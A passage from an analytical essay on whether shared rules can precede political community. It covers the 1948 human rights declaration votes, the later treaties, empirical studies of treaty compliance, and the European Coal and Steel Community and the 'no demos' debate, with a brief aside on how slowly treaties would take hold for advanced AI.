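The drafters used similar methods elsewhere. Communist and capitalist governments both voted for Article 17, which gives everyone the right to own property "alone as well as in association with others". A capitalist could find private ownership in that wording, and a communist collective ownership. The article also forbids arbitrarily depriving people of their property but does not define "arbitrarily".

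Article 3, on the right to life, does not mention abortion or the death penalty. Chile and Lebanon wanted it to protect life from conception, and the Soviet Union wanted it to abolish the death penalty in peacetime. Either addition would have made the article clearer, but fewer countries would have voted for it.

The most important choice was what kind of document to write. Britain wanted a treaty, and several smaller states thought a declaration alone would achieve too little. The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to begin with a declaration. At Geneva, the Commission divided the work into a declaration, a binding covenant, and measures to implement the covenant, but only the declaration was ready by the end of 1948.

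American officials had domestic reasons for caution. Southern states enforced racial segregation, and southern senators could have blocked a treaty. In October 1947 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People petitioned the UN about the treatment of Black Americans. The Commission on Human Rights had already decided it had no power to act on complaints.

Roosevelt assured the General Assembly on 9 December that the text was not a treaty and imposed no legal obligations. In the same speech, she conceded that no government could get everything it wanted in such a document and that her own delegation was not fully satisfied (Speaking While Female, *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, 1948).

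### The vote and the abstentions

The General Assembly first voted on the articles one by one and adopted 23 of the 30 unanimously. The table gives the votes on the other seven, using the final numbering and the counts in the United Nations' *183rd plenary meeting* (1948), the official record of the sitting.

| Article | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom, equality and brotherhood | 45 | 0 | 9 |
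| 2 (second paragraph) | Equal rights whatever the status of a person's territory | 36 | 1 | 8 |
| 13 | Freedom of movement and the right to leave a country | 44 | 6 | 2 |
| 18 | Freedom of religion, including the right to change it | 45 | 0 | 4 |
| 19 | Freedom of opinion and expression | 44 | 7 | 2 |
| 26 | Education | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| 28 | A social and international order that makes these rights possible | 47 | 0 | 8 |

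The whole text then passed by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. The roll call in the United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) shows that Honduras and Yemen, the other two of the 58 members, did not vote.

Six of the abstaining states had communist governments: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. Andrei Vyshinsky, who had prosecuted Stalin's show trials, spoke for the Soviet Union. He argued that human rights meant nothing unless a state guaranteed them, and that the draft interfered in states' internal affairs. He also wanted the declaration to deny free speech protection to fascist propaganda and to recognise nations' right to govern themselves. The Assembly rejected all four Soviet amendments and voted 45 to 6 against postponing the decision for a year. The Yugoslav delegate complained that the text treated people as isolated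 individuals and did not protect national minorities.

Vyshinsky also attacked the idea that humanity as a whole might replace the sovereign state. He cited the British politicians Anthony Eden, who had said that the atomic bomb obliged the world to abandon its existing idea of sovereignty, and Ernest Bevin, who had predicted that the sovereignty of mankind would replace it. Vyshinsky thought such talk prepared weaker countries to surrender to a stronger one. His own government dominated much of eastern Europe at the time, but his worry was reasonable, because a world community with no agreed way of making decisions could easily become a cover for its most powerful member.

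The governments of Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan shared a religion but did not vote alike. Saudi Arabia objected mainly to the right to change one's religion and to the article on marriage. Egypt had the same two objections but voted in favour. Its delegate said he was stating them openly because his country intended to apply the declaration honestly. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, defended the right to change religion by quoting the Quran.

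South Africa's abstention is the most revealing. Its former prime minister, Jan Smuts, had helped write the preamble to the UN Charter, which affirms faith in fundamental human rights. In May 1948 he lost an election to the National Party, which promised apartheid. South African delegates objected that the declaration went far beyond fundamental rights. They also warned that other states would treat it as a definition of the human rights mentioned in the Charter, so even a non-binding text could be used against South Africa. India had already complained to the UN about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin.

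Canada abstained, along with the communist states, when the Third Committee voted on the complete text, partly because its provinces controlled many of the subjects covered. A few days later it voted in favour in the Assembly. The text had hardly changed, but Canadian ministers disliked being grouped with the communist states.

One remark at the sitting sounds like it came from a member of a political community. Kayaly said that Syria had opposed some points in committee but would go along with the majority, since democracy meant accepting majority decisions. But he was free to vote no, and a majority for a declaration could not have forced Syria to do anything. The communist governments, which lost every vote on their amendments, did not feel bound to support the result.

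### Who had no seat

Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa were the only African members of the UN in 1948. Most of the continent was under European rule, as were Malaya and much of the Caribbean, while Indonesians and Vietnamese were fighting to leave the Dutch and French empires. The UN estimates that about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories when it was founded in 1945. India, Pakistan and Burma had since become independent, which reduced the number considerably, and all three voted for the declaration.

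Defeated Germany and Japan were not UN members. Governments that were members did not always represent their people. Most South Africans could not vote for the government that abstained on their behalf. Chang spoke for the Chinese Nationalists, who lost the mainland to the Communists the following year.

The draft contained a separate article granting the same rights to everyone in trust and other non-self-governing territories. On the last evening Britain, which ruled more of these territories than any other country, proposed replacing it with a paragraph that forbade distinctions based on the status of a person's country. The Yugoslav delegate argued that colonial peoples lived under cruel inequality and needed the article's explicit wording, but the amendment passed by 29 votes to 17, with 10 abstentions. Both versions extended the rights to colonial peoples, who had no say in which was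 adopted.

The absence of colonised peoples matters more to the Declaration's legitimacy than to its adoption. It probably made the text easier to adopt, because their delegates would have pressed for a right to self-determination that the colonial powers resisted. But it also weakens the claim that the text represented humanity as a whole. The strongest reply is that delegates from recently independent countries were active in the drafting, and that Mehta and others wanted stronger guarantees than the great powers would accept.

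### The UNESCO inquiry and Maritain's remark

While the Commission was drafting, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, looked for principles that every culture shared. Its first director-general, the biologist Julian Huxley, hoped to develop a single world philosophy. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) reports that his staff sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires in March and April 1947 and received about sixty responses. A committee met in Paris that summer to examine the responses. E. H. Carr, whose work on international politics had influenced the realists, chaired the committee, and its members included the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu. The committee drew up a list of rights that it thought people of very different philosophies could accept, and sent it to the Commission in August.

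The French philosopher Jacques Maritain introduced the volume of replies that UNESCO published in 1949. He recalled a meeting where someone was surprised that supporters of fiercely opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights, provided nobody asked them why.

Maritain had explained the idea at a UNESCO conference in Mexico City in November 1947. He believed that only his own justification of human rights was sound, and he expected a rationalist to be just as sure of an incompatible one. He thought their continuing argument about the reasons mattered, but that they could still write down the same principles of action and work together on them. He also told the conference that lasting peace required a supranational organisation of the world. Since he regarded this as impossible for the time being, he proposed beginning with practical agreement.

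This describes the drafting of Article 1 well, but such an agreement is only secure for cases people have already discussed. Suppose one person believes in a right to life because God gives it, and another because people need protection from one another. Both can oppose murder, but their reasons may lead them to opposite conclusions about abortion, and the wording they agreed on can't settle the dispute. Maritain expected such disputes over how to rank and limit the rights.

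Later writers sometimes treated UNESCO's inquiry as proof that human rights belong to every culture. UNESCO sent out its questionnaires two months after the Commission's first session began in January 1947, but *The Long and Influential Life of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* wrongly describes the philosophers' work as passing to the Commission before that session.

For *Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Mark Goodale searched archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston for records of UNESCO's human rights survey. UNESCO's volume contained 30 responses. Goodale found 22 more, along with letters from people who had refused to take part. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the time for general resolutions about liberty was over. Other critics regarded the rights of man as a relic of the eighteenth century or as a moral defence of capitalism.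 In one of the published replies, the British critic Herbert Read doubted that rights and freedoms existed on a universal scale. Goodale concludes that it is implausible to read the survey as showing that human rights are universal.

The sample supports him. Just over a third of the questionnaires received a response, most of the respondents were European or American, and those from elsewhere were mainly highly educated people who knew European philosophy well. Even if they had all agreed, their answers would have revealed little about what a farmer in Nigeria or Java believed.

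Goodale also disputes the inquiry's influence. In his account in the UNESCO Courier, most members of the Commission seemed not to know, at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 1947, that UNESCO had been conducting a survey. The Commission voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to circulate UNESCO's report. However, a United Nations document records UNESCO's claim that its staff had been in continuous contact with the human rights division, and that the UN had asked for its comments in July. Both accounts could be true if officials had not kept the government delegates informed.

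Individual thinkers may have had some influence by other routes. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) describes Maritain's formal part in the process as brief and examines his relations with several of the main drafters. But the governments reached agreement in committee by bargaining over words, and did not need the philosophers to establish a common foundation first.

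### The anthropologists' objection

The best-known contemporary objection came from the American anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who wrote it for the UNESCO inquiry and then revised it for publication as the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947). He started from the premise that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respecting individuals also requires respecting cultural differences. He added that science had found no way to rank cultures, and that moral standards are relative to the culture that produces them. He concluded that a declaration based on the values of one culture could not apply to all of humanity. He was thinking of colonial rule, which Europeans had often justified by claiming to civilise the peoples they took control of.

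Two anthropologists replied in the association's journal in 1948. Julian Steward asked whether respect for every culture included respect for Nazi Germany or for a caste system. Herskovits had suggested that people under oppressive governments could appeal to deeper values within their own culture, but Steward thought this abandoned the principle. Homer Barnett objected that the statement presented a moral preference as a finding of science. Anthropologists can show that values differ, but it does not follow that everyone ought to tolerate the differences. Herskovits also relied on a universal standard when he asked every culture to respect the others.

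These replies don't resolve his worry about who writes universal rules. Even if every culture shares some values, a text can be wrong for some of the people it covers if its drafters never consulted them. Chang, Malik, Mehta and the Latin American delegates all shaped the Declaration, which partly answers this worry, but only for the educated elites of independent states.

Anthropologists later changed their position. A declaration by the American Anthropological Association takes the Universal Declaration as its starting point and commits the association to oppose any society that denies its members the chance to realise their humanity. The association's later *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* explains that Herskovits wrote in a personal capacity, although his statement came to represent something of an official view.

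### The war as a common experience

The preamble refers to "barbarous acts which have outraged the conscience of mankind", and delegates constantly mentioned the war, which gave them a practical list of abuses to forbid. For instance, Germany had stripped Jews of their citizenship, and Article 15 gives everyone a right to a nationality. Schabas (2023), in *Codifying the human right to science*, cites an account that the people who wrote the early human rights texts had Nazi science and the atomic bombs very much in mind. He also notes that some scientists in Britain, France and the United States had admired Nazi race science.

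The delegates drew opposite lessons from this shared horror, which is a reason not to call it a community. The French representative argued that Hitler's claim to be master in his own house had led to crimes against the Germans and then against other peoples. Vyshinsky blamed British and French leaders for helping Germany rearm and directing it eastwards. If the French were right, outsiders should be able to judge how a government treats its citizens. Vyshinsky thought countries needed their sovereignty as a defence.

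Support for the declaration did not track wartime suffering either. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people and Poland roughly a sixth of its population, and both abstained. Latin American governments cast 19 of the 48 votes in favour, although little of the fighting had reached them. By 1948 the common enemy had been defeated and the alliance against it had broken up. The war is better described as creating a strong opportunity to adopt the declaration, because after the death camps few governments wanted to be seen voting against human rights.

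The supporters may still have become a "we" in Gilbert's thin sense. By jointly proclaiming a common standard, they gained some standing to rebuke one another for ignoring it. South Africa's delegates evidently expected rebukes even though they had not joined the proclamation.

The vote shows that states can adopt a common moral text without a political community and without agreeing on the text's foundations. It is weak evidence about whether they would accept binding rules, because a government that ignored the declaration broke no treaty. H. V. Evatt, the Australian who presided over the Assembly, called the result a first step for this reason.

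One day earlier, the same Assembly had adopted the Genocide Convention, a treaty that makes genocide a crime under international law. No state voted against it. States without a political community could therefore also agree on the text of a binding rule. They did so after removing political groups from the convention's protection, as the Soviet Union and others had demanded, and the United States did not ratify the convention until 1988.

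After adopting the declaration, the Assembly voted 44 to none, with 8 abstentions, to ask the Commission to prepare a binding covenant and ways to put it into effect. New Zealand's delegate had said earlier that day that the UN would not have met its obligations until it adopted both (United Nations, 1948). Governments took another eighteen years to agree on the wording.

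## How human rights commitments took hold after 1948

The Genocide Convention of 1948 is the oldest of the UN's human rights treaties. It grew largely out of a campaign by Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer who had escaped to the United States. He coined the word "genocide" in 1944 for the destruction of a national or ethnic group, and later learned that 49 of his relatives had died in the Holocaust. In 1946, although he represented no government, he approached delegates in the corridors of the UN and persuaded Cuba, India and Panama to sponsor a resolution declaring genocide a crime. The convention that followed requires states to prevent and punish genocide.

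President Truman asked the Senate to approve the Genocide Convention in 1949. Leaders of the American Bar Association opposed it, and southern senators feared that foreigners would use it to condemn lynching and segregation. Their fear had some basis, since activists petitioned the UN in 1951 under the title "We Charge Genocide". From 1967 Senator William Proxmire spoke for the convention every day the Senate sat, more than 3,000 times in all, until the Senate approved it in 1986. The United States ratified it two years later, on condition that no country could bring a case against it under the convention at the International Court of Justice without its consent. When Yugoslavia tried in 1999, the court dismissed the case.

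Cambodia joined the Genocide Convention in 1950 and Rwanda joined in 1975. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of more than 1.5 million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. In 1994 Rwandan soldiers and militias killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. American officials hesitated to call the killing genocide, partly because they worried that using the word would oblige them to act, and the Security Council withdrew most of the peacekeepers already there. In 1998, fifty years after the treaty was adopted, a UN tribunal convicted a Rwandan mayor, Jean-Paul Akayesu, of genocide, the first such conviction by an international court.

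In 1948, states accepted a duty to prevent genocide, which can require sending soldiers to die for strangers abroad. They were not willing to make such sacrifices for one another, and they did not carry out the duty in Rwanda. This is some of the best evidence for the view that a global political community must come first, though it concerns an unusually demanding duty.

### The covenants and the convention on racial discrimination

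The General Assembly requested a single binding covenant in 1948, but in 1952 it agreed to divide the rights between two treaties. Western governments had argued that a court could enforce a ban on torture at once, while a right to health care depended on what a country could afford. In 1953 the United States announced that it would join neither treaty. Governments also disagreed about who would check compliance and whether colonies had a right to independence. In December 1966 the Assembly adopted one covenant on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights. Each needed 35 ratifications, and both entered into force in 1976, 28 years after the Declaration.

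Both covenants open with the right of peoples to self-determination. Colonised peoples had no seat at the United Nations in 1948 from which to demand that right. A committee of 18 experts reads governments' reports on their own compliance with the covenant on civil and political rights. It can also consider complaints from individuals if their government has accepted a separate protocol, but it cannot force a government to follow its findings.

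Newly independent states did a lot to end the delay. In *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016), the historian Steven Jensen argues that Jamaica, Ghana, Liberia and the Philippines, among others, led the UN's human rights work in the 1960s while the great powers were often indifferent or hostile. Seventeen countries joined the UN in 1960, sixteen of them African. Many of their leaders had lived with racial discrimination under colonial rule, and they pressed for a treaty against it. The General Assembly adopted the convention on racial discrimination in December 1965, a year before the covenants. The convention created the first committee of experts to monitor a UN human rights treaty, and an optional procedure for individual complaints. According to Jensen, governments then found it harder to refuse similar arrangements in the covenant on civil and political rights.

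The new states did share a sense of common membership that came from their experience of racism and foreign rule. It extended to only part of humanity and was based partly on opposition to others, but it helped produce rules for everyone. It did not ensure that these states followed the rules at home. Ghana's government imprisoned opponents without trial, and one of them, the politician J. B. Danquah, died in detention ten months before the vote on the racial discrimination convention.

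### Helsinki

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975, a declaration that ended two years of talks on European security. The Soviet government wanted the West to accept the borders drawn after 1945. In exchange, it accepted a principle on respect for human rights and passages on travel and reuniting divided families. The Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin recalled that Andrei Gromyko, by then foreign minister, reassured colleagues that they would remain masters in their own house.

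Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to report violations to the other signatories, and people in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia soon formed similar groups. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents, including the playwright Václav Havel, published Charter 77. They pointed out that their government had signed the Final Act and ratified both UN human rights covenants, and asked it to obey its own laws. In New York, supporters of the Moscow group set up Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch.

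The immediate result was more repression. The police arrested Orlov in 1977, and by 1982 so many members were in prison or exile that the rest disbanded the Moscow group. Havel spent almost four years in prison. Fewer than 2,000 of Czechoslovakia's 15 million people signed Charter 77 before 1989. But as the communist government collapsed in December 1989, the signatories were ready to negotiate with it, and Havel became president.

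*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) credits the political scientist Daniel Thomas with the view that the communist governments' promises were largely empty but gave activists something to use against them. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the revolutions of 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to send troops was probably more important, and Poland's Solidarity movement, which had about ten million members, grew out of strikes over prices and the dismissal of a worker. Romania also signed the Final Act, but the text alone did little for Romanians, few of whom managed to organise under Nicolae Ceaușescu's police.

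### When human rights became a popular cause

Historians disagree about when people outside governments began to care about human rights. Samuel Moyn argues in *The Last Utopia* (2010) that human rights became a mass cause only in the 1970s. He thinks the Declaration had meant little to the public, and that anticolonial leaders mainly wanted states of their own rather than international limits on what states could do. In the 1970s, many people who had lost faith in socialism and revolution turned to human rights as a more modest hope. In 1977, President Carter made human rights a theme of his inaugural address, and Amnesty International, whose members write letters on behalf of political prisoners, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

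The diplomats Jensen describes were at work a decade before this. In *Evidence for Hope* (2017), the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink goes back further. She emphasises that Latin American governments adopted a declaration of rights in Bogotá in the spring of 1948, months before the UN did, and that jurists from the region had been developing the idea for years. Jensen and Sikkink both reject the view that Western countries invented human rights and exported them.

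Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Moyn looks for a popular movement, and his date fits the evidence for Western Europe and North America. Jensen and Sikkink focus on the people who wrote the rules, who were active earlier and in more places than Moyn allows. Together, their work suggests that most of the important texts came before the mass movement, as the rules-first view predicts. But Moyn's explanation competes with that view, because disappointment with socialism could have created the movement even without the covenants.

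### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the history of a successful norm into three stages. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for people or states with a given identity.

1. **Emergence.** Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the norm.
2. **Cascade.** Once enough governments have adopted it, others copy them, often without much pressure from their own citizens.
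3. **Internalisation.** People take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Women's right to vote went through all three stages. Campaigners in the United States demanded it at Seneca Falls in 1848, and others founded an international suffrage association in 1904. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to grant it, ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States. By 1930 twenty countries had granted it, all of which had strong suffrage movements of their own. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without domestic pressure. Few people today argue over whether women should vote.

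According to Finnemore and Sikkink, norms rarely spread rapidly until about a third of states have adopted them, and it helps if these include the states whose conduct matters most. In May 1997, about sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. France and Britain, which made such mines, began to support the ban that year, and more than 120 states signed a treaty in December. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why the tipping point falls where it does, and that many norms never reach it. For example, many of the women who campaigned for the vote also campaigned against alcohol, but the campaign against alcohol had much less success abroad.

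On this account, governments join a cascade because they want approval from other governments and their own citizens, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. This requires some sense of belonging to a society of states, but only a thin one, since a government can care about its reputation without accepting majority decisions. Women's suffrage also fits the rules-first view badly, because most of the cascade happened before any worldwide treaty on the subject. The UN's Convention on the Political Rights of Women dates from 1953.

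### Does ratification change conduct?

States have little reason to police each other's human rights promises because they can't usefully retaliate in kind. A government can respond to a trading partner's tariffs by raising its own, but torturing people at home is not a useful response to torture abroad. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) tested whether such treaties work anyway, using data from 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's share of seats in parliament.

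Countries that had ratified usually scored slightly better. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture), parties to the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and other countries 2.76. Parties to the convention on women's political rights had parliaments that were 91 per cent male, compared with 93 per cent elsewhere, so the vote had spread much further than political office. After allowing for wealth, war, democracy and other influences, Hathaway found no treaty whose ratification was reliably linked to better conduct, and several where it seemed to be linked to worse. Among full democracies, however, ratification did seem to be linked to better conduct. She suggested that governments win approval simply by ratifying, which reduces the pressure on them to change. In a later article, she named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the parties to the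 torture convention with horrific records.

She did not conclude that treaties cause abuse, because a government's reasons for ratifying may also affect how it behaves, a problem statisticians call selection. For example, one article of the torture convention lets states agree to face complaints from other states. Countries that accepted it averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, and the rest averaged 2.85. The threat of complaints may have restrained the countries that accepted the article, but a government that rarely tortures also has little to fear from accepting it.

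Following one country over time doesn't solve the problem. Argentina's military rulers killed thousands of people after 1976. They fell in 1983, and the elected government that replaced them ratified both the torture convention and the covenant on civil and political rights in 1986. Anyone who simply compared the years before and after 1986 would credit the treaties with the effects of the dictatorship's end. Assigning treaties to countries by lottery would be the ideal test, but it is impossible. Researchers instead compare similar countries, or look for something that affects ratification but has no other effect on abuse, such as how hard a constitution makes it to approve a treaty. They still can't observe whether a government intended to keep its promise.

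Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 countries between 1976 and 1999. They scored each country's respect for basic rights on a five-point scale, based on US State Department reports, and counted how many of six main UN treaties it had ratified. Each additional treaty was associated with slightly less respect for rights (a coefficient of −0.069). Respect was higher in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations (a coefficient of 0.0003 per organisation). If both figures were causal, it would take roughly 230 more organisations to offset one more treaty. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that governments often make empty promises, which campaigners then use to bring about real improvement.

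Selection affects both parts of this finding. A government that allows its citizens to join hundreds of foreign organisations is probably less repressive already. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui repeated their analysis using treaty data from earlier years and got similar results, but a government could still ratify because it expects trouble and wants protection from criticism. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or failed to stop repression that was already growing.

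Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, combined statistics with case studies and reached a more hopeful conclusion. She found that ratification improved practices on average, including for women, children and detainees. The gains were largest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She argues that people in stable democracies already have most of these rights, while people in stable autocracies cannot safely demand them. In other countries, a ratified treaty may help people win a case or recruit supporters. In *Mobilizing Civil Rights* (2023), she states that rights improve where people have both the motive and the means to make demands.

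All this work depends on reports of abuse, and the standard behind those reports may have changed. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that organisations such as Amnesty now look harder and in more places for abuse, and count more acts as abuse. Suppose a country's police beat half of all detainees in 1980 and a tenth in 2000. If researchers missed most of the beatings in 1980 but found nearly all of them in 2000, the country could receive the same score in both years. The error also makes treaties look less effective than they are, because states have ratified more of them over time, so more of the years after ratification fall in the period of stricter reporting.

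Fariss built a statistical model that allows the standard used in annual human rights reports to change from year to year. He anchored it with records of mass killings and similar events, which researchers revise as evidence emerges. The corrected scores show respect for rights improving since about 1980. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017), he applied the correction to ratification and found that countries that had ratified UN treaties respected rights more.

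One of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's checks is consistent with Fariss's claim. When they allowed for differences between years, the treaty coefficient halved to −0.034 and was no longer statistically significant, though they also dropped each country's past record from that version. Another of their checks seems to count against Fariss. In a sample of fifteen countries, State Department reports did not systematically devote more words to torture after a country joined the torture convention. But they compared only the three years before and after ratification, while Fariss's claim is about changes over decades.

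The political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov have objected that the improvement depends heavily on the records of mass killing. Mass killings may have become rarer without any change in how ordinary police treat suspects. Fariss has replied point by point, and the dispute is unresolved.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties in several fields and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. An interview in Nautilus puts the number of treaties analysed at 53. Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that outside trade and finance, the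 only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement through penalties such as fines or expulsion. Treaties with complaint procedures, oversight or transparency rules did no better than others.

An average of this kind can hide individual successes, and it repeats any errors in the studies it includes. Hoffman and his colleagues also converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This let them combine very different studies, but a high value may come from a tiny effect measured precisely. Their findings are a good reason not to assume that a treaty will succeed, but they don't show that human rights treaties have achieved nothing.

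### Courts, movements and elections

Chile shows how an empty promise can acquire force. General Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the Convention against Torture on 30 September 1988, after fifteen years of torturing its opponents. Five days later Chileans voted against extending his rule, and he gave up the presidency in 1990. British police arrested him in London in 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. The House of Lords ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after late 1988, because by then Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention. The British government sent him home on health grounds in 2000, but Chilean judges, who had done little while he ruled, stripped him of his immunity and charged him. He died in 2006 before any court had convicted him.

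Foreign judges were important in Pinochet's case, but Chilean voters had already removed him from office, and Chilean victims and lawyers had kept the evidence. In other countries too, people at home did much of the work. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui mention research linking the torture convention to changes in how Israel interrogated suspects, and UN treaties to the removal of legal barriers facing Koreans in Japan. In their own data, democracies and richer countries repressed less, and a country's past record was one of the strongest predictors of its current record.

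Courts can make a treaty effective only if the government expects to obey them. The political scientists Emilia Powell and Jeffrey Staton argue in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation* that governments take this into account before they ratify. A government that intends to go on torturing has reason to stay out of the torture convention if its judges are strong, but can join and carry on if they are weak. Movements also carry risks, because a government may arrest people who believe that a treaty entitles them to protest, as happened to the Moscow group.

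As the rules-first view holds, human rights texts came early and helped people who had little else. But the political communities involved were national and already existed. Charter 77's signatories were Czechoslovak citizens making demands of their own government, and Pinochet lost a vote among Chileans. The treaties gave members of these communities better arguments and allies abroad, without creating a new political community of all humanity. They worked best in countries where people already had some way to hold their government accountable.

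Some sympathy did grow across borders. Amnesty's members spent time and money on prisoners they would never meet, which was a modest sacrifice for others. But they were a small minority, and sympathizing with a prisoner abroad is very different from accepting the decision of a world majority.

### How long the process takes

The formal steps can be quick. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui give these dates for the main UN treaties:

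| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Parties in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial discrimination | 1965 | 1969 | 157 |
| Civil and political rights | 1966 | 1976 | 147 |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | 1966 | 1976 | 144 |
| Discrimination against women | 1979 | 1981 | 167 |
| Torture | 1984 | 1987 | 124 |
| Rights of the child | 1989 | 1990 | 191 |

The Convention on the Rights of the Child entered into force within ten months, and nearly every state joined it. Yet Poirier and Hoffman report that it had the worst record of any treaty in the studies they reviewed, including increases in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was among the treaties linked to less child labour, though it was not written to reduce it. Fast and nearly universal ratification is therefore poor evidence that conduct will change soon.

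Some other parts of the process can also move quickly. Orlov's group formed nine months after Helsinki because its members already knew one another. Poirier and Hoffman found that studies measured larger effects when a treaty was signed than when it was ratified or entered into force. They suggest that negotiating may itself influence governments. But a government may sign when it has already decided to change, which could produce the same pattern.

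Human rights commitments took hold mostly through slow processes. A country needs years to build courts that will rule against its government, and victims may wait decades for a government that will let them sue. Internalising a new norm usually takes at least a generation, because officials and judges trained under the old one have to retire or change their minds.

Developers of advanced AI release new systems every few months. States could perhaps adopt and ratify a treaty on such systems within a few years, as they did with the rights of the child, and the Council of Europe already has a convention on AI and human rights. The lawsuits, elections and changes in professional habits that help enforce a treaty would probably come several generations of systems later. Slow enforcement still helps against recurring abuses such as torture, because a judgment that comes too late for one prisoner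 can protect the next. It would help far less against a single irreversible disaster, so a treaty meant to prevent one would need inspectors and penalties from the start.

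## The European Union and the dispute over a European people

Europe is the longest trial of the rules-first view, which holds that countries can adopt shared rules before they form a political community. On 9 May 1950, five years after Germany's surrender, the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a single authority. Both countries needed these materials to make weapons, so neither could easily prepare to attack the other once they shared control. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined the plan, and the European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952. It later grew into the European Union (EU), which now has 27 members.

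### Coal and steel

According to the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* (1950), the French government expected to build Europe gradually, through concrete achievements that "first create a de facto solidarity". Joint production would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". It might also lead to a wider and deeper community between countries that had long fought each other, and eventually to a federation.

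Under the proposal, a High Authority of independent members would run the scheme. Its decisions would bind the member states, subject to appeal, but only in two industries. Four years earlier the Soviet Union had refused to accept an international owner for uranium mines, which raises the question of why West Germany accepted an international authority over its steelworks.

Under Schuman's plan, neither France nor West Germany had to rely on the other's honesty for its safety. West Germany had no army in 1950, American troops were stationed there, and the American government supported the plan. An Allied body, the International Ruhr Authority, already controlled how much of the Ruhr's coal Germany could export. The plan improved Germany's position because France would accept the same controls. French steelmakers wanted secure supplies of German coal.

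There was little common feeling to build on. Schuman, the German chancellor Konrad Adenauer and the Italian prime minister Alcide De Gasperi were all Catholics who spoke German and believed in a Christian Europe, but many of their voters had recently been at war with one another. The six countries were also willing to share only some powers. In 1952 their governments signed a treaty to create a common European army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, the High Authority asked for emergency powers over production and the governments refused.

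The Community nevertheless survived, and in 1957 the six agreed to extend their common market to most other goods. Governments gave the European institutions more powers in later treaties. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the EU, made every national of a member state an EU citizen and set out a plan for a common currency. By then, many lawyers were asking where the authority for these powers came from.

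### The claim that Europe has no people

Several Germans asked their country's Federal Constitutional Court to block the Maastricht Treaty. The court considered only the complaint that the treaty would make the right to vote in German elections meaningless. If the German parliament gave most of its powers to the EU, Germans would be electing people who could no longer decide much.

The court approved the treaty in October 1993, but with conditions. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Press Release No. 39/1993 of 12 October 1993* (1993), the judges reasoned that the treaty had not created a European state based on a single European people. Democratic authority for the EU's decisions therefore had to come mainly from the peoples of the member states, through their national parliaments, and the European Parliament could only supplement it. The judges concluded that the German parliament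 must keep substantial powers, and that they would check whether the EU was exceeding the powers its members had given it.

In *The State "über alles"*, Weiler (1995) calls the underlying idea the "no demos" thesis, after the Greek word for a people. He illustrates it by imagining that Germany absorbs Denmark and gives the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would still object, because on this thesis a majority can legitimately overrule a minority only when both belong to the same people. Giving the Danes seats in a European parliament would not help, since other nations could outvote them there too.

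Weiler distinguished two versions of the thesis. The soft version, which he attributed to the court, holds that a European people might form one day. The hard version holds that this is unrealistic and undesirable. Weiler criticised both for treating a people as something that exists before politics, with its own language, history, culture and sometimes descent. He also thought the court contradicted itself by accepting that a stronger European Parliament could add legitimacy while denying that there was a European people for it to represent.

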